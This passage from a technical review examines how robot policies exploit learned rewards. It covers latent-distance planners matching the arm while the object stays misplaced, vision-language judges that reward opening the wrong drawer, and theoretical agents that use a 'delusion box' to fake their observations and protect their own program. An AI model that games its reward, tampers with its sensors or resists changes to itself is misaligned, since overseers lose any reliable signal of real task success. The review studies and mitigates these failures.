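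A probe can multiply a weak signal, but Euclidean distance uses it as it is. Take a latent with two independent Gaussian coordinates, one equal to the arm's position and the other to a tenth of the cup's position, with both positions in standard units. A probe recovers the cup perfectly by multiplying its coordinate by ten. According to a formula in the proof by Hu and colleagues, the ordinary correlation between squared latent distance and the squared distance between cup positions is

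(1 + 1/α⁴)^(−1/2)

where α is the scale of the cup's coordinate. For α = 0.1 the correlation is 0.01. These are the same weights as in the cup example, so its cup would be fully decodable and almost irrelevant to the distance.

SCALE adds one term to LeWorldModel's training loss:

L = 1 − corr(‖z_i − z_j‖², ‖q_i − q_j‖²)

where z is a latent and q contains the true state variables, each scaled to the same spread. Every training step uses 4,096 pairs of images, half from the same stretch of a recording and half from different recordings. The loss falls as pairs that are far apart in the true state move farther apart in the latent space. The planner stays the same and needs only images.

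Planning improved on all five tasks with both search methods that Hu and colleagues tried. With an improved form of the cross-entropy method, the average success rate over five search budgets rose from 64% to 71% on Cube, from 64% to 68% on Push-T and from 83% to 93% on Two-Room. It rose by about 2.5 percentage points each on Reacher and PointMaze. With the ordinary cross-entropy method, the gains ranged from 0.3 to 11.7 points.

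The regression version shows how much of this comes from the distances themselves. It used the same true variables and made them easy to decode but left the correlations almost unchanged. SCALE beat it on four tasks, though only narrowly on Reacher. On Push-T, regression did slightly better than SCALE (69% against 68%) despite a correlation of only 0.18, while DINO-WM had a correlation of 0.70 but succeeded in only 52% of attempts, perhaps because its predictions were less accurate. A good match between latent and true distances over all pairs is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for planning well on Push-T.

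SCALE requires distances between true states during training. A simulator supplies them, but on a real table someone would have to measure the cup's position, which goal images were supposed to make unnecessary. The designer also has to choose which variables to include. On Cube, six of the nine variables describe the gripper and three describe the block. All nine have the same spread, so even a latent that matched these distances perfectly would give the gripper about twice the weight of the block. Hu and colleagues show that latent distance can neglect the task's state and that training can correct this, but their correlations do not show that agents end up with the arm matched and the object out of place.

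### Different states with the same image

If the gripper hides the cup, every cup position behind it produces the same image and therefore the same reward, regardless of the encoder or distance function. The problem is worse if the designer photographs the goal with the gripper in front of the cup, because the arm can then match the photograph with no cup on the table.

Depth causes a milder version of the problem. Suppose a cup 8 cm tall stands 1 m in front of a camera with a focal length of 500 pixels. It appears 40 pixels tall. Moving it 5 cm to the side shifts it by 25 pixels in the image. Moving it 5 cm straight back makes it about 2 pixels shorter and, if it stands in the centre of the view, hardly shifts it. Because the same error is much less visible in depth than sideways, an encoder trained on these images will probably give depth errors less weight.

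Nair and colleagues say in a footnote that RIG assumes each image contains everything relevant to what happens next, and suggest adding memory for tasks where it does not. Memory could help a policy keep track of a hidden cup, but the reward still compares images. LEXA's world model, for example, has a memory, but LEXA deliberately computes temporal distance from image embeddings that exclude it. A second camera at another angle would help more, because the cup is less likely to be hidden from both.

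In the best-known exploit of this kind, a grasping agent blocked the camera's view with its hand, but its reward came from a human judge. Latent-distance rewards have the same problem because of how cameras work, but there seems to be no equally clear documented case.

### Irrelevant details in the goal image

The robot can't control some of the incidental details in a goal photograph. If the afternoon light adds 0.3 to every squared distance, the end states keep the same ranking, but even a perfect result fails a success threshold of 0.5 (0.25 when squared). Details that the robot can change are more of a problem. If someone has moved a second mug since the designer took the photograph, the robot gets a higher reward for putting it back.

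Which details of a goal image are irrelevant depends on the task. In RoboKitchen, an attempt succeeds only if the robot leaves the other objects undisturbed, so the rest of the goal image is useful.

Several examples of success can help show which details matter. *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning* (2018) used five images per task to learn a reward for arranging a rope of pearls into a given shape. In 30 test tasks, the median error was 0.27, compared with 0.54 for a reward based on pixel distance and 0.59 for one based on an autoencoder's latents. The error measure compared only the rope's shape, not its location. Distance to an image generally penalizes the wrong location too, which may explain part of the gap.

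Another approach is to specify only the object. *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* (2026) replaces the goal observation with a target pose, from which a small network predicts a goal embedding. On Cube the target doesn't specify the arm's pose, so the network also receives the current latent. Removing the current latent lowered success by up to 10 points. When it was included, at least one version of the network did about as well as a complete goal observation in every setting. The designer no longer has to choose an arm pose, but planning did not clearly succeed more often.

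### Telling exploitation from failure to learn

An agent can match the arm's pose in a goal image and leave the cup out of place without having exploited its reward. Mendonca and colleagues compared LEXA with other methods, including DIAYN, which learns a set of distinguishable skills without any reward for approaching a goal, then picks the skill that best fits the goal image. On pushing tasks, DIAYN also matched only the arm. It had no goal distance to exploit, so the cause was a failure to learn how to push.

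Telling these cases apart requires measuring at least the final latent distance and the object's true position on the same attempts. In a task from *LEAF* (2020), a robot arm pushes a puck through a narrow corridor. Latent distance is the only training reward, and the evaluation uses the puck's actual position. If latent distance falls during training but the puck's distance from its goal position does not, the agent is gaining reward without doing the task. If neither falls, the agent has not learned to gain the reward.

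Planners choose actions by predicted distance, so they require a third measurement, which compares a plan's predicted cost with the cost of the image that results from carrying it out. *PhyLatent* (2026) describes how to obtain this for failed attempts on Cube by restoring the simulator to the moment of a decision and carrying out a candidate plan from there.

| Measurements after a failure | Likely cause |
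|---|---|
| Predicted and real distance both low, object misplaced | The planner exploited the latent distance |
| Predicted distance low, real distance high | The planner exploited a prediction error |
| Predicted distance high, although a known solution scores better | The search missed a good plan |

Whether a failed state's cost is low depends on which state it is compared with. The state in the goal photograph has almost zero cost by construction, so no failed state can score much lower. It is more useful to compare failed states with one where the object is in place and the arm is elsewhere, as Sakib and colleagues did in their tests. Their planner is the strongest simulated case of exploitation here. It failed with exact physics and a latent that contained the object, and its cost function gave the hand too much weight. The 65 successes with nearby targets show that the robot and the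 search could move the objects. Short plans still contributed to the failures, since the true goal had the lowest cost of all.

*Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) diagnosed failures on shorter tasks and found other causes. Each goal had a known solution, such as the recorded actions that produced the goal image on Push-T. In 17 of DINO-WM's 20 failures on the Push-T development tasks, the known solution had a lower predicted cost than all 900 recorded candidates, so the planner had missed a better plan. The candidate with the lowest predicted cost also didn't usually match the arm while leaving the object out of place. It put the block in place in 53 of 64 tasks and both the block and the pusher in place in 44, so in at least nine tasks only the block was in place.

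On Meta-World, the known solution never had a lower predicted cost than the planner's candidates. Jia and colleagues found that the same cost separated successes from failures well when they computed it from the images the robot actually reached, with a score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On predicted images, the score was 0.54. The planner was exploiting prediction errors. In one attempt, the model predicted an open door, but the door stayed half open. This fits with Sakib and colleagues' result, because latent distance can be a good guide over short tasks and still fail when the goal is far away.

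More search makes this kind of exploitation worse. If all candidates are equally good and their estimated costs have independent Gaussian errors with standard deviation σ, the lowest of N estimates falls below the true cost by about σ√(2 log N). This is 4.3σ for 9,000 candidates and 4.6σ for 36,000. The formula is only a rough guide here because the cross-entropy method adapts its samples. In the experiments, a search four times as large lowered the real cost only where failures had come from plans the search missed, and the reduction was clear only for DINO-WM.

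Changing one component at a time gives similar evidence when someone has not recorded all three distances. Without its separate exploration policy, LEXA had the same temporal reward but did not discover the harder tasks, which is a failure to learn. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) reports that planning with V-JEPA 2.1 never succeeded at placing an object with a robot arm, while a model that represents objects separately succeeded in 76.7% of attempts. A better predictor with the same goal cost raised V-JEPA 2.1's overall success from 35% to 58%, so prediction errors caused some of the failures. But even when computed from real images, V-JEPA 2.1's cost followed the arm's distance to the goal less closely than Slot-JEPA's did, so the cost contributed too. These results don't show whether the arm matched its goal pose while the object stayed behind.

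Physical robots provide less evidence of exploitation. In *Extremum Flow Matching for Offline Goal Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a Talos humanoid reached kitchen goals given as images in 30% of attempts. Its policy was a version without reinforcement learning. Most failures were learning and control errors, in which the robot moved its hand inaccurately while grasping objects or handling a door.

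The arm tests by Zholus and colleagues are more informative because the robot started in the same pose as in the goal image, and only the object differed. The arm already matched the goal, yet in most attempts the robot moved it and grasped the object, so the object affected the cost enough to make the arm move. Larger models did better with the same kind of goal and the same planning settings, which suggests that model quality caused at least some of the failures. If the arm stayed in its starting pose while the planner's cost was low, that would be strong evidence that the cost underweights the object.

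## Success classifiers and vision-language rewards under optimisation

A single goal photograph contains incidental details that an agent can match in place of the outcome. In many photographs of the finished task, those details vary while the outcome stays the same, so a network can learn which details to ignore. A success classifier is a network trained this way. It outputs the probability p(s) that image s shows the finished task, and the usual reward is the logarithm of that probability:

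r(s) = log p(s)

Other designers state the goal as a sentence and use a model trained on images and text to score how well the camera images match it. These rewards avoid some of the problems of goal photographs, but they still depend on how a network scores camera images, and a policy can learn to produce high-scoring images without achieving the goal.

### From a distance to a classifier

The latent-distance reward is a special case of the classifier reward. In *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) began one test with a hand-written success probability, e^(−d), where d was a simulated robot's distance from its target. The logarithm of this probability is −d, which is the reward RIG uses if d is instead the distance between a latent and the goal embedding. A thresholded latent distance is also a classifier, whose success region is a ball around the goal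 embedding.

A trained classifier can accept several different outcomes as success. Singh and colleagues trained a robot to put a book on a shelf with several empty slots, using example photographs that showed the book in different slots. The trained robot usually chose the nearest slot. With a single goal photograph, it would have had to use the slot in the picture, wherever it started.

This flexibility has a cost. Latent distance rises again when the latent overshoots the goal embedding, but a classifier's score need not fall when the cup overshoots its spot. Suppose the cup starts at 0 cm, its spot is 20 cm to the right, and all the examples of failure show it within 5 cm of the start. A simple classifier might learn

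p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5(x − 12)))

where x is the cup's position in centimetres. This separates the training images well. It gives 0.98 when the cup is on its spot, and over 0.999 when the cup is at the table's right edge, 60 cm from the start. The policy therefore earns slightly more by pushing the cup to the edge. A larger network would draw a more complicated boundary, but no training image shows it what to output at 60 cm.

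### Why a fixed set of failures is not enough

During training, a policy shifts towards states that the classifier scores highly. If the classifier wrongly gives a high score to an unfamiliar state, the policy gains reward by going there. Singh and colleagues argue that a fixed classifier can avoid this only if its examples of failure cover the whole state space, which is impractical for camera images.

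Fu and colleagues tested a fixed classifier trained on equal numbers of success states and states reached by random actions. In one task, a simulated four-legged robot started 3 m from its goal and still finished an average of 2.71 m away.

Their remedy, called VICE, keeps training the classifier while the policy learns:

1. Run the current policy and collect the states it reaches.
2. Train the classifier to distinguish a person's examples of success (the positives) from those states (the negatives).
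3. Improve the policy using the updated classifier, then repeat.

If the policy starts pushing the cup to the table's edge, images of the cup there become negative examples and their reward falls. The results table gives the average final distance from the goal over five runs, in a version that rewards success at every step. The last column shows ordinary reinforcement learning with a true reward of 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere.

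| Task | Fixed classifier | VICE | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, from images | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Four-legged robot | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pushing an object, from images | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

Agents trained with VICE outperformed agents trained on the true reward on two tasks, probably because log p can rise before the robot reaches the goal region. However, VICE used many example success states (500 for the four-legged robot, 1,000 for the maze and 10,000 for pushing).

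Fu and colleagues also offered a different objective. Adding up log p over an attempt asks for success at every step, but a person usually wants the cup on its spot once. The alternative maximises the probability of succeeding at least once, which follows from

P_t = p_t + (1 − p_t) P_{t+1}

where p_t is the classifier's probability at step t and P_t is the probability of success at that step or later. In a test with a simulated running robot, this brought the robot within 0.97 of its target at the closest point, compared with 2.01 for the every-step version. However, the formula treats each step as a fresh chance. If the classifier gives a doubtful state a probability of 0.3, staying there for ten steps yields 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. That beats reaching a state with probability 0.9 at the last step, even though ten looks at the same misplaced cup provide no more evidence of success than one.

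### Successes among the negatives

*SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024), which presents a software package for training real robots, describes VICE as labelling every state the policy visits as a failure. As the policy improves, more of those states are true successes.

This does less damage than it might seem to. Suppose an ordinary classifier trains on equal numbers of positives and negatives, and the robot's successes look just like the person's examples. If a fraction q of the robot's states are successes, the best possible classifier gives a success the probability

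p = 1 / (1 + q)

The classifier gives a successful state a probability of 1 when the robot never succeeds, 0.67 when half its states are successes and 0.5 when all of them are. Failures still get a probability near zero, so successes still rank above them. VICE also accounts for the overlap between the success examples and the robot's states by including the policy's action probabilities in its classifier.

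The argument fails if the robot's successes look different from the examples. If the person took the photographs in the morning and the robot practises in the afternoon, the classifier can use the light to separate positives from negatives. It can give all the robot's images a low probability, including those with the cup on its spot. The same can happen to a valid outcome that the person forgot to photograph, such as the book in a third slot. More training on the policy's own states makes these errors worse because it adds more successes labelled as failures.

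Singh and colleagues reduced this problem in 2019 by asking a person to label selected states. At fixed intervals, the system shows the person the image with the highest predicted success probability since the last question, and the person says whether it shows a success. Singh and colleagues found this more effective than the common method of asking about the images the classifier is least certain about. False positives that attract the policy have high scores, so asking about the highest-scoring image checks the states where exploitation is most likely.

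They tested the idea on a real arm, with 80 example images for each task. Training took one to four hours and used 25 questions for pushing a mug, 50 for draping a cloth over a box and 75 for the bookshelf. The questions covered less than 0.5% of the robot's steps. The table gives success rates over ten trials.

| Task | Fixed classifier | VICE | Questions alone | VICE with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
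| Pushing a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Draping a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Placing a book on a shelf | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

With only ten trials, the intermediate percentages are imprecise, but the fixed classifier clearly failed on all three tasks. This version of VICE was also more efficient than the original, which needed millions of steps. For the cloth task, Singh and colleagues also tried a simpler reward based only on how far the robot's hand was from its goal position. The robot moved its hand to the right place but did not drape the cloth.

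Even with these questions, some successes remain among the negatives. When the person confirms a success, the published algorithm adds it to the positives but leaves it in the store of past states it samples for negatives. The positive label should usually have more influence, because the image is one of about a hundred positives but one of thousands of possible negatives. Successes the person never sees have only negative labels. Because the person judges only an image, their answers cannot correct errors that the camera does not show.

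### Similarity between an image and a sentence

Writing a sentence takes far less effort than collecting even 80 photographs for every new task. CLIP, a model from 2021, has one encoder for images and one for text, and its training moves each image's embedding towards that of its caption. A designer can encode the sentence "the cup is on the coaster" and reward the robot for the similarity between the sentence's embedding and that of its camera image. RoboCLIP uses related embeddings to compare a video of the robot with a video of a demonstration.

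Vision-language rewards are latent-distance rewards in the strict sense. LIV, a later model built for robot control, compares an image with a sentence using cosine similarity c, which is commonly converted to a reward as (1 + c)/2. Since cosine distance is 1 − c, this reward equals one minus half the distance. Unlike with a goal photograph, the two vectors come from different kinds of input, and pretraining on captions determines which images and sentences are close together. Captions seldom specify which of two similar objects a hand is touching, so the distance may not reflect that difference.

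Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) included LIV in *CRITICHACK*, a larger study of learned rewards. In one simulated task, an arm had to stack a red cube on a wooden block, with a second cube nearby as a decoy. The arm used a diffusion policy, which produces actions by gradually refining random noise. In these runs, the policy stayed frozen, and training changed only which of 24 stored noise patterns it received. The table combines four training runs, each tested on 64 attempts with a blue decoy.

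| Version | LIV similarity | Red cube stacked | Blue cube stacked instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −0.170 | 81 of 256 | 72 of 256 |
| Trained with LIV | −0.163 | 16 of 256 | 177 of 256 |
| Trained with true success | −0.177 | 226 of 256 | 17 of 256 |

Training with LIV raised the similarity but ruined the policy, while training on true success lowered the similarity. The two trained versions differ by only 0.014 on a scale from −1 to 1, but that was enough to drive the optimisation. LIV did not always favour the decoy. None of the four runs with a decoy nearly the same red as the target reliably increased wrong stacks, nor did any of six runs on a drawer task, but none of these ten runs reliably improved success.

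### Models that judge a video

A vision-language model can also take the instruction and the robot's video and return a score. RoboReward-8B, a general model with 8 billion parameters fine-tuned on robot data, rates a video from 1 to 5. Robometer takes an instruction and frames from a video, and outputs a success probability and an estimate of progress.

Vision-language models that process the instruction and images together throughout the network have no separate goal embedding from which to measure distance. In principle, such a model can detect that the robot has opened a different drawer from the one named in the instruction. It can also evaluate events over time, which a distance to one image can't. But like a distance computed with a frozen encoder, its score for each input stays fixed while training optimises the policy to reach inputs with high scores.

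Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, measured how often a general model with no extra robot training gave false positives. They cut expert demonstrations off at different points and asked the model whether the task was complete. When the task was to put a can in its place, the model recognised every finished clip but judged 26.1% of the unfinished ones complete, often because the robot had picked up the can.

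That rate matters more when success is rare. If a policy succeeds in 10 of 100 attempts and the same error rates apply, the classifier rewards those 10 successes and about 23 failures, so 70% of the rewards go to failures. On another task, fitting a nut over a peg, the predicted reward rose during training although the agent never succeeded.

Gumbsch and colleagues corrected the judge by rewriting its instruction before training. A second model proposed new wordings, and the system kept those that scored better on clips from three demonstrations. The score was the share of unfinished clips correctly rejected plus 0.01 times the share of finished clips correctly accepted. For the can, false positives fell from 26.1% to zero, while the share of finished clips accepted fell from 100% to 68.8%. The missed successes are tolerable because they slow learning without rewarding a failure. But the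 weighting favours rejection so heavily that an instruction that makes the model reject everything scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01. The search seldom recovers after finding such an instruction, so the method runs several searches and keeps the best result.

Some of the new instructions described the scene wrongly, including one that called a blue stick red, apparently because this fitted how the model perceived the image. The new instructions still improved success by up to 40% across four simulated tasks, and with them a real robot put a lid on a pot about as well as it did with a hand-defined success test. Scores from RoboReward and RoboCLIP mostly failed to produce meaningful success rates on the simulated tasks.

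The perfect rejection rate is limited evidence that the judge is reliable, because every unfinished clip came from a successful demonstration. These clips test whether the judge can recognise an incomplete task. None of them shows the robot performing the right action on the wrong object, or the odd behaviour that a policy may discover during training.

General models for rating generated videos have other weaknesses. In *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained models that generate videos of robots and found high-scoring cases in which blur hid physical defects, little moved, or the background had become simpler. One blurred video scored 0.79 out of 1 for visual quality. The examples were selected, so they do not show how often the fault occurs, and two of them scored only about 3 out of 5.

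Their alternative judge records what happens in the video before it receives the instruction, which makes it less likely to report what was supposed to happen. Its weighted formula alone would give 0.3 to a clear, physically plausible video of a failed task, so a separate rule sets the score to zero when the evidence shows failure or is insufficient to judge.

### Success and wrong-object failures rise together

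False positives are easiest to notice when true success stays at zero. Luo and colleagues found a less obvious case, in which a policy improved at the task but also became more likely to act on the wrong object.

Their main task was to open the middle drawer of a simulated cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further and did not complete the task. Outcomes were judged from the simulator's records, which the reward models never saw.

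Training adjusted all 252 million parameters in the part of the diffusion policy that produces actions. Each run used 5,040 practice attempts. Five runs used Robometer's success probability as the reward, and five used how far the middle drawer was actually open. Luo and colleagues tested the policy from each run on the same 512 starting conditions. Before this training, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table gives changes in percentage points.

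| Reward during training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The Robometer and true-completion runs differed only in the reward, so the reward caused the 9.2-point difference in wrong-object failures (95% interval 5.4 to 13.0). Three more runs of each kind, with new random seeds, reproduced the effect. Judged by success rate alone, training with Robometer would have appeared to be working.

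The published recipe adds Robometer's progress estimate at each step and treats the task as finished once the success probability passes 0.6. The threshold doesn't help, because it accepted 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes on drawer attempts from a related experiment.

The effect also appeared when Luo and colleagues ran the simulation-trained policies on a physical arm with a matching cabinet, using 120 trials for each kind of training. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% with the original policy to 24.2% after training with Robometer, but were 10.0% after training with true completion. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and 20.0% with true completion. The 14.2-point difference in wrong-object failures between the two kinds of training has an interval of about 4 to 25 points, so its direction is well supported but its size is uncertain.

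### How an accurate judge can miss the error

Robometer had looked accurate on the original policy's attempts. Its AUROC was 0.850, meaning that a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But when only wrong-object failures were compared with successes, its AUROC was just 0.539, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

The overall AUROC is an average, weighted by how common each kind of failure is. The original policy had 72 wrong-object failures and 352 others, mostly attempts that made little progress. Robometer separated successes from these other failures with an AUROC of 0.914, so

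(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 = 0.850

Even if every wrong-object failure had scored above every success, the total would still have been 0.76. When a test set is full of easy failures, the total can hide that a model is completely unable to recognise the failure that training will favour.

Luo and colleagues then changed the instruction but kept the same videos. When the instruction was to open the top drawer, Robometer still gave attempts that had opened the middle drawer an average score of 0.75, compared with 0.60 for those that had opened the top drawer. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, all the scores fell almost to zero. Robometer therefore used the instruction to recognise the kind of task but not to identify the drawer. RoboReward-8B also failed to tell the drawers apart.

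### Which outcomes optimisation makes more common

An outcome can become more common without being the one that scores highest. Luo and colleagues explain this with a standard result about KL-regularised optimisation, in which training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for departing from the original policy:

E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the original policy's distribution over attempts, π is the new one, KL measures how far the two differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one attempt to another brings no gain, so r − β log(π/π₀) must be the same for every attempt. Rearranging gives

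π(attempt) ∝ π₀(attempt) · exp(r / β)

Optimisation multiplies each attempt's original probability by a weight that grows with its reward. If the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average reward exceeds the average reward of the alternatives.

To illustrate the effect, we use the drawer policy's starting shares, a β of 1, and invented scores of 0.8 for successes, 0.75 for wrong-object failures and 0.2 for other failures.

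| Outcome | Starting share | Score | Weight | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.80 | 2.23 | 25% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.75 | 2.12 | 20% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.20 | 1.22 | 55% |

Successes score highest, but wrong-object failures also increase, because both outcomes replace the many low-scoring failures. With these scores, weakening the penalty to β = 0.16 would raise wrong-object failures to about 35%. Weakening it further would leave few other failures, and successes would start to replace wrong-object failures too. If wrong-object failures scored 0.8 and successes 0.75, strong optimisation would instead remove the successes.

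Luo and colleagues observed that second pattern in drawer runs that only chose among the 24 noise patterns. In one run, Robometer's average score rose from 0.30 to 0.79 while successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. The derivation does not depend on how the reward works, so it also applies to a latent distance that gives a good score when the arm matches the goal but the cup is out of place.

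Full training of a neural network does not follow the formula exactly, because training can create behaviour that the original policy never produced. When Luo and colleagues reweighted the original policy's recorded attempts to match the rise in Robometer's score, the formula predicted 9.7 points more success and 7.2 points more wrong-object failures. Over all eight runs, success actually rose by 10.0 points and wrong-object failures by 10.2. For a reward from a separate success classifier, the formula predicted a 33-point rise in success, about twice the actual rise.

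### A prediction made before training

The cube-stacking task was a stronger test because Luo and colleagues fixed their predictions in advance. The original policy chose a cube mainly by its position. Stacking the decoy was therefore an alternative to stacking the target, and the relevant comparison was between the scores for the two outcomes.

When the decoy cube was nearly red, Robometer scored stacks higher if the robot took the cube from the second position rather than the first, whether that cube was the target or the decoy. With the target in the first position, target stacks averaged 0.55 and decoy stacks 0.67, so the formula predicted more wrong stacks, and they rose from 20% to 69%. With the cubes swapped, target stacks averaged 0.73 and decoy stacks 0.52. The formula predicted no increase, and wrong stacks fell from 18% to zero. In a third arrangement, some decoys were blue, and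 Robometer scored these much lower. Wrong stacks again fell from 18% to zero, as the formula predicted.

This suggests a check that takes the designer little effort before training. The designer runs the original policy a few hundred times, labels the outcomes and compares the average reward of wrong-object failures with that of the attempts they could replace. The check's predictions were correct in all nine studies in which Luo and colleagues trained the full policy, though they made two of the nine predictions after training.

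The designer has to know which behaviours the failure competes with. In the second cube arrangement, decoy stacks scored 0.52 and all attempts averaged 0.34, so comparing the two, as on the drawer task, would have wrongly predicted an increase. The check also covers only failures that the designer has thought to label and that the original policy already produces.

### Removing the reward for moving the wrong object

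Gentler optimisation only slows the rise in wrong-object failures under Robometer, which grew steadily as the policy moved away from its starting point. One alternative was a small success classifier trained on 384 labelled drawer attempts, some from policies that had already trained on a learned reward. It gave wrong-object failures low scores. When training started from another drawer policy, this classifier raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures, whereas Robometer increased those failures by 3.8 points. Multiplying the classifier's output by Robometer's score gave no further benefit. As with VICE, the behaviour of policies under optimisation provided useful negative examples, but here the examples were correctly labelled.

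Luo and colleagues also found a fix that needs no labels. After each simulated attempt, they copied the simulator's state, returned every object the instruction did not name to its starting position, and rendered the images again for Robometer to score. If the robot had opened the upper drawer, the new images showed the drawer back in its starting position, so there was no apparent progress to reward. On the original policy's attempts, the average score of wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while the scores of successes barely changed.

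Training with the re-rendered reward raised drawer success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9 points, almost the same results as training with true completion. On the physical arm, 10.8% of trials ended in wrong-object failures, compared with 24.2% for the ordinary Robometer reward. In the cube arrangement where wrong stacks had reached 69%, they disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. Re-rendering the images without resetting the objects did not help, so the improvement came from the reset.

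A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than 1 mm, made the drawer policy much worse. The original policy had nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 successes. Training with the rule cut successes to 25 out of 512.

The repair requires a simulator during training and a correct list of the objects named in the instruction. It also hides damage. If the robot knocks over a glass on its way to the drawer, the altered images still show it standing, so the policy gets no signal to avoid knocking it over.

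## Utility functions defined on a world model

Methods that use goal photographs, success classifiers or vision-language judges all score camera images, so an agent that could choose the camera's output could choose its own score. In 2011 theorists studied an extreme form of this problem, in which idealised agents plan perfectly and can rewrite their own observations. One proposed remedy was to compute an agent's utility from the world state its model infers. A utility function assigns a number to each possible course of events, and the agent acts to maximise the expected total. The agent calculates this number itself, whereas it receives a reward as a signal.

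### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined a device between the world and the agent's senses. At each step the agent sends out an ordinary action and a small program d. The world produces an observation oᵉ, and the agent receives

o = d(oᵉ)

At first d passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can replace it with any program, including one that ignores the world and always outputs the same picture. Ring and Orseau meant this device, the delusion box, as an abstraction of the control that a capable agent would probably gain over its own sensors.

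They compared four agents based on AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run. AIXI considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and gives simpler ones more weight. The four agents differ only in their utility functions and in how they weight the future.

| Agent | Utility | Uses the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward contained in the latest observation | Yes |
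| Goal-seeking | 1 when the observations satisfy the goal, otherwise 0 | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 when the agent predicts its next observation correctly, otherwise 0 | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | Higher when the observations were less probable in advance | Not consistently |

The reward-seeking agent can program the box to report the maximum reward, 1, at every step. It may be unsure whether the box exists, so let P be the probability it gives to this, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), which generously assumes full reward in any world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

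P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

With r̄ = 0.5 the threshold is two thirds, and with r̄ = 0.9 it is 91%. An agent that already gets high reward needs to be more certain, but it can gain that certainty by exploring.

The goal-seeking agent has no reward signal to overwrite. Its utility is

u(h) = g(o₁, …, o_t)

where h is the history of actions and observations up to step t. The function g depends on observations alone. If the goal is a picture of the cup on its spot, then pushing the cup there and programming the box to show that picture satisfy g equally well. The agent also prefers early success, because each further step halves the value of reaching the goal. Suppose the shortest sequence of observations that satisfies the goal has length L, and doing the task takes l steps. The agent uses the box once P exceeds 2^(L − l). If a single picture is enough and the task takes six steps, a 3% chance that the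 box exists will do.

The prediction-seeking agent uses the box to give itself observations that it can easily predict. The knowledge-seeking agent has the opposite aim, so it prefers observations from the world, because it learns little from those generated by a program it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau call all of these claims "arguments" rather than proofs, and their claim about the knowledge-seeking agent strictly applies only to a version that already knows its environment. They expect the learning version to behave similarly.

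With the box, the reward-seeker only has to overwrite its reward and can still observe the world, but the goal-seeker has to replace its observations, so it can no longer see what is happening. Ring and Orseau also considered letting the environment overwrite the agent's program. They argued that in a simple case the best reward-seeker then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its program intact, because once the box supplies full reward, the only remaining threat is losing the program that operates it.

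### Inferring the state before computing utility

The knowledge-seeker avoids the box, but designers seldom want an agent that only seeks surprises. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) looked for a remedy that would work for other goals. He began with the example of his own dogs, which were out of sight but which he believed were resting in the kitchen. He cared about the dogs in his mental model rather than anything he could see at that moment.

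The agent first uses its history to choose the most probable model of its environment, which is the program q that maximises

P(h | q) · 2^(−|q|)

where |q| is the program's length. A good model makes the observed history likely and is short. The model has internal states, which stand for things in the world, and usually many sequences of internal states z could have produced the same history. The agent computes a utility for each one and averages them by probability:

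u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

If u_q is 1 when the cup is on its spot and 0 otherwise, u(h) is the probability that the cup is there, given everything the agent has done and seen.

The history h has to include the agent's actions. A picture of the cup on its spot is good evidence that the cup is there if the agent left its camera alone, but no evidence if the agent programmed the box to show that picture. The function g in Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent cannot distinguish these cases because it leaves out the actions.

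This kind of utility function is harder to write because the designer must write it before the model exists. Hibbard proposes writing a specification that the agent later matches to something in its learned model. His example is "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", which requires the agent to find both John Smith and his health in the model. Until some step M, the agent follows a training utility function that makes it learn about its environment, and then it switches to the model-based one.

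### Guessing a variable that the agent never sees

Hibbard's main example has an environment with three hidden variables, s, r and v, each true or false. They change as follows:

s_t = r_{t−1} xor v_{t−1} with probability 0.99, and the opposite with probability 0.01

r_t = s_{t−1}

v_t = r_{t−1}

"Xor" is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The agent normally sees s and v but never r. The delusion box is a switch that lets the agent replace both observations with values it chooses. The agent also makes a guess at each step, and its utility is 1 if the guess equals "the environment variable that is not observed" and 0 otherwise.

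The agent can learn that r exists by watching the two visible values. They usually repeat a seven-step cycle, with occasional disturbances. Two true-or-false variables have only four possible states, so something else must store the position in the cycle. If the agent blinds itself for a few steps and then looks again, the cycle has usually continued uninterrupted, so this memory must be in the environment. Hibbard also used a program to test 1,458 candidate sets of simple rules, and only the rules above (without the disturbance) reproduced the cycle.

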